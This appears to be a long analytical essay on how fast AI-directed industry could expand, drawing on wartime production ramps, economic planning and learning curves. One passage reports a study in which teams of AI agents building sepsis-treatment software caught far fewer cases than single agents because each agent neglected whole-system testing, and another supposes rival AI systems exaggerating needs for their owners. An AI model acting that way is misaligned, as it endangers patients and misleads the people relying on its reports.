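Growth in Krugman's example would not fade if the country could manufacture workers, as long as materials and land kept pace. If the country still invests a fifth of its output, and robots to operate the new equipment cost almost nothing, equipment and workers both grow by 20 per cent a year, and so does output. Growth stays at that rate because each worker still has $10,000 of equipment. If the robots cost as much as the equipment they operate, growth stays at 10 per cent a year.

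The main reply to the catch-up objection is that an AI-directed economy that builds more of today's factories, power stations and machine tools is also copying, though it copies its own plants instead of a richer country's. Binder argues that economists expect frontier growth to depend on new ideas because they assume that nobody can manufacture workers. Young's evidence suggests that the East Asian economies got most of their growth by adding labour and capital, and a robot economy could keep adding both.

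Catch-up growth also doesn't explain the wartime ramps well. The United States was already the world's leading industrial economy in 1940, yet its aircraft output more than doubled each year on average until 1944, largely because factories made more of existing designs. A country at the frontier can still increase its output of a product very quickly if it has a good design and can find the workers and materials.

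### What has to exist before anyone can copy it

This reply works only if someone first has a robot worth copying. The robot has to do most factory, construction and maintenance work, last long enough to repay its cost, and be made from parts that other robots can produce. Binder thinks the hardware is close. Operators have used remote manipulators on radioactive material since the late 1940s, surgeons operate through machines, and some amputees farm and weld with a two-fingered hook that has no sense of touch. A fairly simple mechanical body can therefore do skilled work if its controller is good enough.

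These examples are good evidence that robots don't need hands as capable as ours. We can learn much less from them about cost and durability, because people used remote manipulators mainly where nobody could safely go, and could accept slow work and high prices. Denain and Rivière found that most buyers of humanoids still want them for research or publicity, which suggests that manufacturers don't yet have a design worth making by the hundred million.

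The factory's methods must also work without tacit skill, the know-how workers can't fully write down. Countries that copied factories usually had to move people as well as machines. Brandt and colleagues describe how China's planners moved whole factory communities from Shanghai and other coastal cities to develop the interior. The chipmaker Intel later adopted a policy, called Copy Exactly, of reproducing an existing plant's equipment and settings in minute detail at a new one, because engineers could not always tell which small differences would ruin the chips. Even so, Intel trained the new plant's staff at the old one.

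If robots learned these undocumented skills from recordings, from human operators or by practice, developers could copy what one robot had learned to all the others. Until that happens, part of the expansion will depend on the people who have each skill.

### Known chemistry, missing industry

American synthetic rubber shows that a country can know the science behind an industry and still be far from having one. In 1929, chemists at the German company I.G. Farben made Buna S, a rubber suitable for tyres, by combining the chemicals butadiene and styrene. Germany was producing it in large plants by the late 1930s, and the Soviet Union had made a related rubber since 1932. Standard Oil of New Jersey obtained the American rights to Buna S, but I.G. Farben withheld the manufacturing know-how.

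Early in 1942, Japan captured the plantations of Malaya and the Dutch East Indies and cut off about nine-tenths of America's natural rubber. The government paid for new plants, and the main tyre companies shared their research and agreed on a standard recipe by March. The first new plant was making rubber within weeks.

| Year | US synthetic rubber, all types (tons) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | about 8,000 | |
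| 1942 | 22,000 | 2.7 |
| 1943 | 232,000 | 10 |
| 1944 | 763,000 | 3.3 |
| 1945 | 820,000 | 1.1 |

Synthetic rubber output in 1944 was about equal to the country's total rubber consumption in 1941. But for most of the first two years, the United States had far too little rubber even though it had a proven recipe. It had to build plants to make butadiene and plants to turn it into rubber, and both needed valves, compressors and steel that the Navy and the makers of aviation fuel also wanted. Tyre factories had to change their methods because synthetic rubber was harder to work. Heavy truck tyres made from it overheated, so manufacturers still had to mix in natural rubber.

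The tenfold growth of 1943 came when plants the government had ordered the year before began to open together. Over the four years, the average multiplier was 3.1, lower than the 4.65 that Denain and Rivière use for the same industry. Both averages are sensitive to the choice of first year, because growth from a small base produces large multipliers.

### Which precedent fits which task

Forecasts of robot production often treat three tasks as one, though they take very different amounts of time.

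| Task | Suitable precedent | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying a known design | US military aircraft, 1940–44 | Output grew 2.0- to 2.6-fold a year |
| Bringing a new design to volume | Synthetic rubber; the B-29 bomber | About two to four years before large-scale output |
| Inventing the design | The jet engine | 14 years from Frank Whittle's patent to a British jet fighter in service |

Industrial robot arms belong in the top row. Factories have used them for decades, and their makers know how to produce them, so wartime aircraft are a reasonable comparison if demand suddenly rises. A humanoid that works well as a prototype is closer to American rubber in 1941. The B-29 was also slow to get through this stage. The Army asked for designs in early 1940 and ordered 250 bombers more than a year before the first one flew, but the B-29 did not enter combat until June 1944, after mechanics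 had spent months correcting faults in finished planes.

If no robot can yet do the necessary work, production history is of little use to a forecaster. The jet engine took 14 years partly because Whittle struggled to raise money, and other inventions have taken much more or much less time. How soon a suitable robot appears depends on research, so a forecaster should estimate the wait separately before applying any production multiplier.

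### When catch-up growth is a fair comparison

Catch-up growth is a good comparison for the period when AI directs human workers. Much of the gain would come from bringing ordinary firms up to the standard of the best, so growth would slow once the gap narrowed, as it did in Japan. The comparison also suits a poor country that imports robots and automated factories from a richer one. That country might grow faster than Korea did, because it would not have to spend a generation educating its workforce.

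The fast growers may be too optimistic a guide to how fast the whole world could grow. Korea and Singapore could import machine tools faster than their own industries could have learned to make them, but the world economy has no outside supplier. If every country tried to automate at once, they would all compete for the same limited output of machine tools, motors and chips. Growth would then depend on how quickly the industries that make these goods could expand, even if every design already existed.

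Once robots can do nearly all the physical work, including making more robots, the same comparison understates how fast industry could grow. Korea's growth slowed after it had moved most of its available workers into modern industry. Its companies also had to pay those workers, who consumed most of what the country produced. A robot workforce would grow with the factories, and its owners could reinvest a much larger share of the output.

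## Would abundant planning and engineering remove the bottlenecks of past ramps?

AI that directs human workers would have to beat the wartime rates through better planning, and American planners of the early 1940s left plenty of room for improvement. In June 1942 the War Production Board, the agency that ran war industry, received up to 130,000 applications a week from manufacturers who needed help getting steel, valves, motors or paint brushes. If the product mattered enough, the board gave the manufacturer a priority rating, and suppliers had to fill its orders before any with a lower rating. The ratings were originally A, B and C, but officials added AA and then AAA when the A orders began to compete with one another.

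A rating gave a firm a place in a queue but did not guarantee it any material, and officials handed out more high ratings than the available material could satisfy. *Defensive War*, part of an official history published in 1946, traces the breakdown to the first half of 1942, when the government placed over $100 billion in war contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in any earlier year. Contractors could apply their rating to any material they thought they needed. The Board allocated scarce materials each quarter, but the ratings had no expiry date, so they bore little relation to its allocations.

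The war programmes took materials from one another. Merchant ships used steel that the Navy needed, and the Navy took aluminium from aircraft. Locomotive plants switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more, because the officials in charge of tanks did not know about the locomotive shortage. According to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines stopped for short periods in the summer and autumn of 1942 for lack of materials.

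Such confusion can reduce output. Suppose three shipyards each need 50 tonnes of steel to finish a ship, but only 100 tonnes are available. If all three have the same priority and share the steel equally, each gets about 33 tonnes and none can finish a ship. If a planner instead gives 50 tonnes each to two of the yards, both can finish their ships.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The Board first tried to plan the use of metals by giving each plant its own ration. From mid-1942 it required metalworking firms to report their products, stocks, orders and expected needs. Critics objected that many manufacturers couldn't say which metals went into which orders, and that component makers seldom knew where their products would end up. The reports did uncover large surplus stocks. The Army also had a selfish reason to oppose the scheme, which would have replaced the military's own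 priorities system, so the scheme's short life is not a clean test of central planning.

The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced in November 1942, covered only carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium at first. War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) included instructions for drawing up bills of materials, which list what goes into a product. The plan worked in four steps:

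1. Each claimant agency, such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, stated how much of each metal its programmes would need in the coming quarters.
2. A committee at the Board compared the requests with the expected supply and cut them until they fitted.
3. Each agency received a fixed quantity of each metal and divided it among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed on part of their share to subcontractors, who did the same for their own suppliers.

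If an agency received 1,000 tonnes of aluminium for a quarter and each bomber took 10 tonnes, it had enough for 100 bombers, so orders could no longer exceed the supply of metal. The Board expected that controlling these few metals would put nearly everything else in order. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), fourteen agencies were claiming metal by the time the plan came into full operation in July 1943.

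The plan depended on large cuts to what the services wanted. In January 1942 their programmes for the year came to about $60 billion, while the Board's experts thought industry could produce at most $40 billion. Industry beat that estimate by 10 per cent but still fell about $16 billion short of the programmes. Better allocation might have closed some of that gap, but someone also had to decide which weapons the country would do without.

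Components remained a problem, since a shipyard could have all its steel and still lack valves or motors. When a supplier had more top-rated orders than it could fill, it took them by date, so the Navy might receive electrical equipment for a ship a year from launching while the Army waited for something urgent. In 1943 the Board began to approve delivery schedules for the scarcest components and asked contractors to trace each one to the finished weapon it was for. By February 1944 it had to simplify the tracing because the paperwork had made it unworkable. Computers could have removed that obstacle, and AI could also read drawings and contracts that nobody had put into a standard form.

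*Full Tide of War* calls the wartime controls an extraordinary success, though as a government history it is not a neutral source. Officials thought well enough of the plan to bring it back during the Korean War, when *Time* reported that it would replace another confusing set of stopgap priorities.

Better planning came too late to explain the fastest growth. Military aircraft output grew 3.17-fold in 1941 and 2.48-fold in 1942, when coordination was at its worst, and 1.80-fold in 1943, when the plan took effect. Much of the difference arose because the earlier growth started from a smaller base. Industry also had idle workers and spare capacity at first, so a badly planned programme could grow quickly without taking much of either from other programmes. By the autumn of 1942 that slack was gone, and each allocation mistake delayed other production. An AI-directed expansion that started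 from a fully employed economy would need good planning from the beginning.

### Which delays could more thinking shorten?

| Cause of delay | Wartime example | What better planning could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design and tooling plans | Ford had to adapt car-making methods to bombers | Remove most of the delay |
| Scheduling and finding suppliers | Some plants held surplus metal while others stopped for lack of it | Remove most of the delay, if the information is accurate |
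| Shortage of one kind of material | Few mills could roll wide steel plate | Redesign products to use something else |
| Machine-tool output | The Board had to ration new tools | Send tools where they add most, but someone still has to build more |
| Smelting, curing and transport | Aircraft needed half of the country's aluminium | Little, until new smelters, methods or routes are ready |

Engineering can sometimes get around a physical shortage. Victory (1942), an official wartime bulletin, reported that the Board told steelmakers to persuade users of steel plate to adopt designs suited to strip mills. Strip capacity had grown, while capacity to roll wide plates was very limited. The redesign let more products go ahead without the plate mills, though it didn't make those mills any faster. Similarly, builders can use concrete panels hardened elsewhere instead of waiting for concrete to cure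 on site.

Suppose a production ramp takes 24 months, of which 40 per cent is design, planning and other thinking. If AI makes all of that instant, the time falls by 9.6 months:

24 × (1 − 0.40) = 14.4 months

Removing 40 per cent of the schedule makes the ramp 1.67 times as fast. In general, removing a share c of the schedule gives a speed-up of 1 ÷ (1 − c), which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Eliminating planning and engineering time would cut Willow Run's three years to one only if that time took up two-thirds of the schedule. For a tenfold speed-up, it would have to take up 90 per cent.

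The 40 per cent is only an illustration. For a new and difficult product such as the B-29, the true share may have been higher. The share is lower for the second or third plant making a proven product, because engineers have already solved most of the problems. So abundant engineering helps least with copying known designs, which produced the fastest historical growth.

Better planning can also let physical steps overlap. Suppose the remaining 14.4 months consist of 6 months to put up the building, 5 months to make the machine tools and 3.4 months to install and test them. If the toolmakers work while the builders do, the tools are ready before the building is, and the job takes 6 + 3.4 = 9.4 months. The last column below assumes that industry can double its capacity every 9.4 months.

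| Schedule | Months | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 1.41 |
| Thinking becomes instant | 14.4 | 1.78 |
| Building and toolmaking also overlap | 9.4 | 2.42 |

Overlapping the physical steps adds more to the growth rate than making all the thinking instant, and the result is close to the wartime growth of aircraft production. But sustaining that rate requires toolmakers to double their output every 9.4 months too. If every company orders machine tools at once and the wait grows from 5 months to 12, the overlapped schedule takes 15.4 months. This cancels the gain from overlapping and some of the gain from instant thinking.

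Overlapping the stages of a project also makes mistakes more expensive, as the Army found with its early orders for the B-29. Builders may pour foundations for machines whose design later changes. Better simulation would catch some design faults earlier, but a company making a product for the first time would still find others in testing.

### Is a tenfold gain from AI-directed workers plausible?

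Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate for Forethought is of how much a given workforce can produce, not how fast production can ramp up. Their three factors multiply to 12, which they round to about 10. They call their paper a rough research note, and each factor needs separate testing.

Forethought expects a factor of 2 from making ordinary workers more like the best. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but this is weak evidence because wages also vary with local prices, danger and union contracts. Studies of output within single firms are better evidence, and suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. AI advice can prevent wrong measurements and wasted trips to the storeroom, but it can't supply stamina. If coaching closed half the gap, average output would rise by a factor of 1.25 to 1.5. To reach a factor of 2, the average worker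 would have to match the very best, or AI would have to push people beyond today's best performance, which Forethought thinks is possible.

The factor of 3 for better-run firms looks too high. It comes from comparing top firms with the average, but a top firm may have newer machines, a valuable patent or a product that sells at a higher price, which AI managers can't give to every competitor. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Chad Syverson reported that an American plant near the top of its industry makes almost twice as much as one near the bottom from the same measured inputs. A plant near the top would then make about 1.4 times as much as a typical one. Direct evidence on management suggests a smaller gain. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile plants free advice from consultants, and productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first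 year. AI could give better advice to every worker all day, but a factor of 3 would require a rise of 200 per cent.

For the last factor of 2, there are probably enough office workers to fill the extra manual jobs, although many would need training. Machines are a tighter limit, because the extra workers would have to share the existing ones. Binder's growth rates imply that existing American plants would make about 1.4 times as much at emergency hours, and a little over twice as much if their machines never stopped.

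| Source of the gain | Forethought | A more cautious estimate | Basis for the cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.25 to 1.5 | Closing half the gap with the best workers |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.4 | Matching plants near the top, with the same inputs |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.4 | Running existing plants at emergency hours |
| Combined | about 10 | about 2.5 to 3 | |

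Even on the cautious figures, if the gain arrived over three years, output would grow by roughly 35 to 43 per cent a year, at least twice as fast as American industrial production grew during the war. The factors may overlap, though, since a firm is well run partly because its workers waste less time. Some industries would also gain much less than others. Aluminium smelters already run day and night, and if their output hardly rose, the supply of aluminium would limit every factory that uses it.

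### Could an AI plan an economy?

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the classic objection to central planning, argues that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship has room for more cargo. People on the spot have this knowledge, but much of it would be out of date or lose its detail by the time it reached a planner. Prices let people act on it without reporting it to a planner. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and users economise, even if they never hear about the mine.

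Wartime planners had this difficulty. In January 1943 the U.S. Naval Institute listed several ways to estimate how much raw material industry needed, from government forecasts to metal producers' order books, but conceded that nobody had yet found a method for collecting the necessary facts. The Controlled Materials Plan partly avoided the problem because Washington set only the totals, and agencies and contractors who knew their own products decided the details.

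In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig reconsider Hayek's argument. They argue that AI can turn local know-how into data that others can store and use, and that it greatly increases how much information one decision-maker can process. Both changes could favour larger firms and more centralised control.

Erdil and Besiroglu are less sure about a whole economy. When Patel asked them whether central planning would be the best system after general AI arrives, Erdil guessed that it probably would not be, but thought nobody had worked through the question in detail. Besiroglu gave two reasons why planning might improve. People have to both observe and interpret, but sensors could send their observations to a central system with far more computing power. The planner could also be a much larger model than the ones carrying out its instructions, whereas a chief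 executive's brain is about the same size as an employee's. Erdil added that markets exist partly to give people the right incentives, but developers may be able to choose their AI systems' preferences.

They also saw that these advantages might not be enough, because the economy would grow more complicated as the planner improved. Patel suggested that Apple, with today's computers, could perhaps run the economy of ancient Uruk, but not today's world economy.

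A reader commenting on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* distinguishes between using prices to calculate where resources should go and using them to get people to reveal what they want and would give up for it. The commenter expects a superintelligence to do the calculation well, since it could learn how much wood and work a table takes without asking a carpenter. Finding out how much a particular person would need to be paid to dig trenches is harder, because that person may be the only one who knows.

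The second problem is smaller for an industrial ramp than for an entire economy, because a planner trying to build as many factories as possible doesn't need to know which restaurants people prefer. But the problem didn't go away during the war, when everyone was supposed to share a goal. Supply officers routinely asked for more than they needed, and for earlier delivery than they needed. Investigators found shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently wanted escort vessels.

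AI could expose some of this exaggeration by counting the steel in each yard and comparing it with the construction schedule. It would have more trouble judging whether one service's deadline was more urgent than another's. If rival companies or governments each had their own AI, those systems might exaggerate for their owners more convincingly than a supply officer could. A single owner with reliable AI systems throughout its supply chain would avoid much of this problem, so the case for planning is strongest inside one company or economic zone.

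### What can teams of AI agents coordinate?

In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The work took about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant was already working on the same task. He thought the result showed nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what this kind of formal checking can now do.

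The agents needed 29,500 intermediate theorems, or about 2,700 a day. They coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform that members of the Columbia research group DAPLab (2026) helped build. It keeps mathematical statements in a single tree that records which depend on which, so many agents can work in parallel. According to Anthropic, the platform also stores each statement separately from its proof and describes it in ordinary language, which helps agents find and reuse one another's work.

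A tree of theorems, like a bill of materials, shows what has to be finished first and lets a manager find the missing part that is holding up the most work. The Fermat proof is therefore good evidence that AI teams can divide a very large job, track tens of thousands of dependencies and combine the results. The team also had a plan to follow, like a factory copying a known design, because its proof stayed close to Andrew Wiles's original.

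Supply chains are harder to manage than proofs in three ways that matter for a ramp. Steel used in one ship is unavailable for another, so planners have to allocate it. The Fermat team never faced this problem, which broke the priorities system, because any number of agents can use the same proved theorem. A factory also can't make parts with a machine tool until the tool has been built, whereas an agent can build on a theorem's statement while another agent is still proving it. Finally, proof-checking software rejects a faulty step almost at once, but a bad valve may pass inspection and fail months later, after workers have installed the same kind in a hundred ships.

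The best test would compare the output of similar factories or building sites with and without AI schedulers, but none of the forecasters cites such a comparison. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a scheduling rule found by its AlphaEvolve system recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide, which suggests that gains can be small where scheduling is already good. Most factories and building sites run less smoothly than Google's data centres, so they may have more to gain, but their data are also much poorer.

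Teams of agents can also miss problems that a single agent would catch. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it was impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the percentage of cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's.

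The agents in the team tended to stay within their own assignments. They were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. Across the models tested, these differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work.

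The size of the problem varied greatly. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's team scored only 3 points below the single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues measured how teams traded safety against cost, so their results don't show that a team would produce less, but they suggest that a factory built by many agents could have faults between its parts that no agent saw as its job to find.

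Human planners at the War Production Board faced this problem too. One vice-chairman controlled materials and another controlled production, and the production chief reportedly complained that the aluminium arrived in shapes that aircraft makers couldn't use. In February 1943 the Board put one man in charge of both jobs. An AI in that position could follow far more detail, but it would need authority over stocks and deliveries at every supplier, including suppliers owned by someone else.

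## Could AI shorten the learning period of a new production line?

A factory with a good design, working machines and enough aluminium still starts slowly. Its workers take far longer to build the first units than later ones, and they have to scrap or repair many of those first units. A learning curve is economists' term for the fall in labour hours or cost per unit as cumulative output rises. If AI let a new plant start near the bottom of that curve, it could beat wartime schedules even if its buildings went up no faster.

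Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published the standard formula in 1936. Under Wright's law, hours fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units built doubles:

hours for the nth unit = hours for the first unit × n^(−b)

If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the hours per unit by 20 per cent, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b = 0.322. The hundredth unit takes 100^(−0.322) = 0.227, or about 23 per cent, of the first unit's hours, so the same workforce can make more than four times as many units a week as at the start. Hours per unit don't fall by the same proportion again until the ten-thousandth unit.

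### What made wartime hours fall?

American yards built Liberty ships, wartime cargo vessels, to a standard design, and the labor hours per ship fell so steeply that the ships became a textbook case of learning by doing. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to add data that earlier studies had lacked on the yards' investment in equipment and the quality of the ships. Including the investment changed the estimated rate of learning, and the quality data suggested that the yards had saved some of the hours by building worse ships.

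Ignoring new equipment can make learning look more important than it was. Suppose hours per ship fall from 100 to 50 while the yard installs cranes that would have cut them to 70 on their own. Learning then accounts only for the fall from 70 to 50, a 29 per cent reduction, but anyone who ignores the cranes will credit it with the full 50 per cent. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, read Thompson's evidence as showing that output per worker rose mostly because of the extra capital.

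Lafond and colleagues used changes in wartime orders, in three sets of data, to separate the effect of experience on costs from a steady trend over time. In most industries output grows steadily for years, so experience and time advance together and nobody can tell which one lowers costs. Wartime orders rose, levelled off and fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, reached 400 vehicles a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours per vehicle kept falling. The percentages below are converted from the study's coefficients.

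| Wartime data | Saving per doubling of experience | Saving per year from the time trend | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 23% | one third |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 5% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven groups of products | 7% | 5% | 54% |

Without a time trend, Lafond and colleagues estimated that labour hours fell 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, matching Wright's figure, when they compared levels of hours. The estimate was 16 per cent when they compared monthly changes, the method they prefer. Adding the time trend lowered these estimates only slightly, to 19 and 14 per cent. Total costs fell much more slowly than labour hours, partly because the labour data come mostly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast, and perhaps because plants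 were replacing labour with machines. The contract prices are the weakest evidence of the three data sets, because the effect of experience disappeared when each group of products was allowed its own trend.

The split between experience and time matters for very fast ramps. On the labour figures, the two together save about 28 per cent per doubling if cumulative output doubles every eight months, but only 18 per cent if it doubles every two months, because less time passes between doublings. Forecasters who apply a learning curve from a slowly growing industry to an industrial explosion may therefore overstate how quickly costs would fall. AI could offset the smaller savings by speeding up whatever drives the time trend, such as research and better tools, but forecasters would have to assume that separately.

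Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, raises a more basic doubt about wartime learning curves. He used monthly reports from 61 aircraft plants and found that those with the most cumulative output had already been more productive in the preceding year. The government gave more orders to plants it expected to deliver, so some of the correlation between experience and productivity arose because productive plants got more work. Lafond and colleagues assume that military needs determined demand, which is reasonable for the choice between bombers and fighters but less so for the choice between two bomber plants.

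To get around this, Ilzetzki predicted each production line's orders from how many aircraft of the same broad type other plants were making. A surge in demand for bombers, for example, came from military strategy and had little to do with how well any one plant was run. When a line's orders rose by 1 per cent relative to other lines, its productivity rose by about a third of a per cent within a year. If that relationship holds for large changes, doubling orders would raise productivity by about 26 per cent. He could not separate the effect of current output from that of accumulated experience, because the two were too closely correlated.

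The gains were 60 to 100 per cent larger in plants that had been using their machines or workers most heavily early in the war. These plants moved from near-handmade aircraft to production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and did more to reduce absenteeism and quitting. Ilzetzki argues that managers find such changes worth the trouble when they can't meet demand any other way. If he is right, the less stretched plants could have made improvements that nobody was looking for. AI engineers could look for such improvements in every plant, because their time would cost so little.

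### Falling hours and falling productivity

All of this seems to conflict with the work of the economic historian Alexander Field. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he estimates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945, or about 18 per cent in total. Over the whole period from 1941 to 1948, it fell by 1.4 per cent a year. It had risen by about 3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941.

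In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) adjusted manufacturers' value added for inflation using consumer prices. He then subtracted the growth of labour and capital from the growth of value added, as Young did for East Asia, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and counted government-funded plants as capital. The wartime figures are shaky because, as Higgs noted, munitions had no market price, and they made up about 40 per cent of manufacturing in 1944. Field relies more on comparing 1941 with 1948, both largely peacetime years. Part of the decline between those years probably reflects equipment built to make weapons that nobody was ordering any more.

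Field uses two bombers, the B-24 and the B-29, to explain the conflict. The cost of each fell as plants made more of them, but a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24 on average. Whether bomber production became more efficient depends on how many B-24s one B-29 was worth, and no market ever set that ratio.

Converting a plant has the same effect. Suppose a car plant needs 40 hours to make $1,000 worth of goods at fixed prices. After switching to aircraft it needs 100 hours, and two years later it needs 50. The hours needed on the new line have halved, but the plant still produces 20 per cent less per hour than before the war. Ilzetzki's result is also consistent with this, since he compared production lines, and one line's productivity can rise relative to the others while conversions and shortages lower productivity across the sector. Thompson's cranes help explain the remaining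 discrepancy, because extra equipment raises output per worker without necessarily raising output per combined unit of labour and capital.

For AI-directed industry, the number of new products therefore matters as much as the speed of learning on each one. A robot maker that releases a new model every six months keeps returning to the expensive early part of the learning curve. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (1999) found that aircraft makers carried over only some of their experience from one generation of aircraft to the next, and that even experience with the same aircraft faded over time. AI systems with complete records should lose much less experience over time, but what they learned about an old gearbox may not apply to a new one.

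### How a plant learns

A new process starts as a recipe, a list of materials, temperatures, speeds and settings that worked in a laboratory or pilot plant. In *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, Terwiesch and Xu (2004) describe a ramp-up as closing the gap between the recipe and what happens on the factory floor, where batches are larger, equipment is less precise and staff are less specialised. The usual measure of progress is yield, the share of output good enough to sell.

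Engineers improve a new production line partly by running experiments on machines that could otherwise be making products. Christian Terwiesch and Roger Bohn modelled this trade-off in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (2001). High prices early in a product's life make each lost unit expensive, but early improvements are also worth more because they apply to everything the plant makes afterwards.

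Suppose a line can process 1,000 units a week with a yield of 50 per cent, so it makes 500 good units. If the managers give a tenth of its capacity to experiments, good output drops to 450. If those experiments raise the yield by two percentage points a week, weekly output passes 500 in the fourth week, and the line has recovered all its lost output by the end of the seventh. A manager with a deadline in week five would skip the experiments. Better-chosen experiments would take up less capacity for each point of yield gained.

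Each improvement to the recipe also makes some of what the plant has learned irrelevant. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, freezing the recipe for a while can be worthwhile even if changing it costs nothing. Freezing works best when engineers understand the process poorly, learning is hard and demand is growing steeply, as would be true of many new factories in an industrial explosion. Intel adopted its Copy Exactly policy around 1991 for this reason. Before then, yields had dropped when it moved a process from the development plant to volume production. Under the policy, yields kept rising after such moves, but Intel had to equip its new factories with older machines.

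AI could make this problem worse if it proposed a hundred improvements a day, each with side effects it could not foresee, because those side effects would keep disrupting the line. If it could predict them, the problem would ease and there would be less reason to freeze anything.

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied detailed records from a car assembly plant and found that workers were important in discovering problems but did not retain most of the knowledge gained. Much of it became part of the plant's own systems for measuring and correcting its work. NBER's summary of the research, *Learning by Doing* (2012), reports that the average defect rate halved with each tenfold increase in cumulative output, a fall of about 19 per cent per doubling.

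The plant made nearly 200,000 cars a year, or roughly 4,000 a week. At that pace, going from the 2,000th car to the 20,000th takes less than five weeks, the next tenfold increase takes most of a year, and the one after that takes nine years. Most of the learning that delays a ramp therefore happens in the first weeks or months. Shortening this period would help a company that opens one plant, but it would help much more in an economy that doubles every year, where half of all plants at any time would be less than a year old.

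### Experiments that take a month

Chip factories probably experiment more than any other kind of factory. *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, by Bohn and Lapré, reports that yields of new processes sometimes start well below 50 per cent, and that one percentage point can be worth millions of dollars a month. The process is so complicated that engineers make no change until they have tested it. They plan each test, set it up, run it and analyse the results. Even when a test batch goes to the front of every queue, which roughly halves the time, this cycle generally takes more than a month. A factory might have 50 experiments under way at once.

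Suppose each cycle of experiments takes 45 days, including five for planning and five for analysis. If AI makes both instant, the cycle takes 35 days, and engineers can fit ten cycles into a year instead of eight. To learn ten times as fast, they would have to learn about eight times as much from each cycle. They could choose better experiments or run more of them in parallel, though running more would take up capacity and slow the normal batches.

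Better choices may speed up learning a great deal. At one chip company, Bohn and Lapré found that the cumulative output needed to raise yield by ten percentage points ranged from under 10 to more than 200 disguised units. They attribute the range to better systems for experimenting and observing, lessons from other products and differences in resources. A 20-fold range within one company suggests that a plant that learns badly today could plausibly learn ten times more from each unit. It is weaker evidence that AI could do ten times better than the best plants.

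*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that yields rose because of deliberate efforts to improve them, whereas most earlier studies had treated learning as a by-product of production volume. This suggests AI could shorten the learning period, because it would supply abundant engineering for those efforts.

Other kinds of production also have steps that wait for physical results:

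- Chemical plants can't simply multiply a laboratory recipe. A reaction that works with 10 grams may behave differently with 10 kilograms, so engineers have to try it at the larger scale.
- Toolmakers cut a mould or die, press trial parts, measure them and correct the tool, often several times.
- Durability tests take as long as the wear they measure. Running a robot's gearbox for 10,000 hours takes almost 14 months. Heavier loads shorten the test but may cause failures that would not occur in normal use.

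### Simulation, diagnosis and shared lessons

Simulation could move some of this learning to before the plant opens. Engineers already use digital twins, computer models of a product or factory, to test layouts and robot movements. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026), simulations of robots used to fail as soon as the lighting or an object's shape changed, and large AI models trained on sensor data may help to fix this. But a simulation can only include causes that somebody has modelled, so it is more likely to reveal that a robot arm will hit a pillar than that a chemical nobody suspected is contaminated.

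Measured gains from using AI to start up a factory are hard to find. The Economist describes pilots, partnerships and forecasts, but no plant that reached full output sooner because of AI. Its best example of steady improvement is Siemens' factory in Amberg, Germany, which makes about 20 times as much as it did in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers. That growth averages less than 9 per cent a year over 36 years, and it covers decades of ordinary automation.

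Diagnosis looks more promising in the short run, because factories already record large amounts of data. Bohn and Lapré distinguish controlled experiments, in which engineers change something on purpose, from natural experiments, which use small variations in normal production. Natural experiments are cheap and can have huge samples, so AI could search them continuously for the cause of a fault. But they can't show what a new machine or procedure would do, and they can mislead. If defects rise on hot days, the cause may be the heat or the temporary staff who work in summer. Engineers still run a controlled test before they put a repaired tool back into production.

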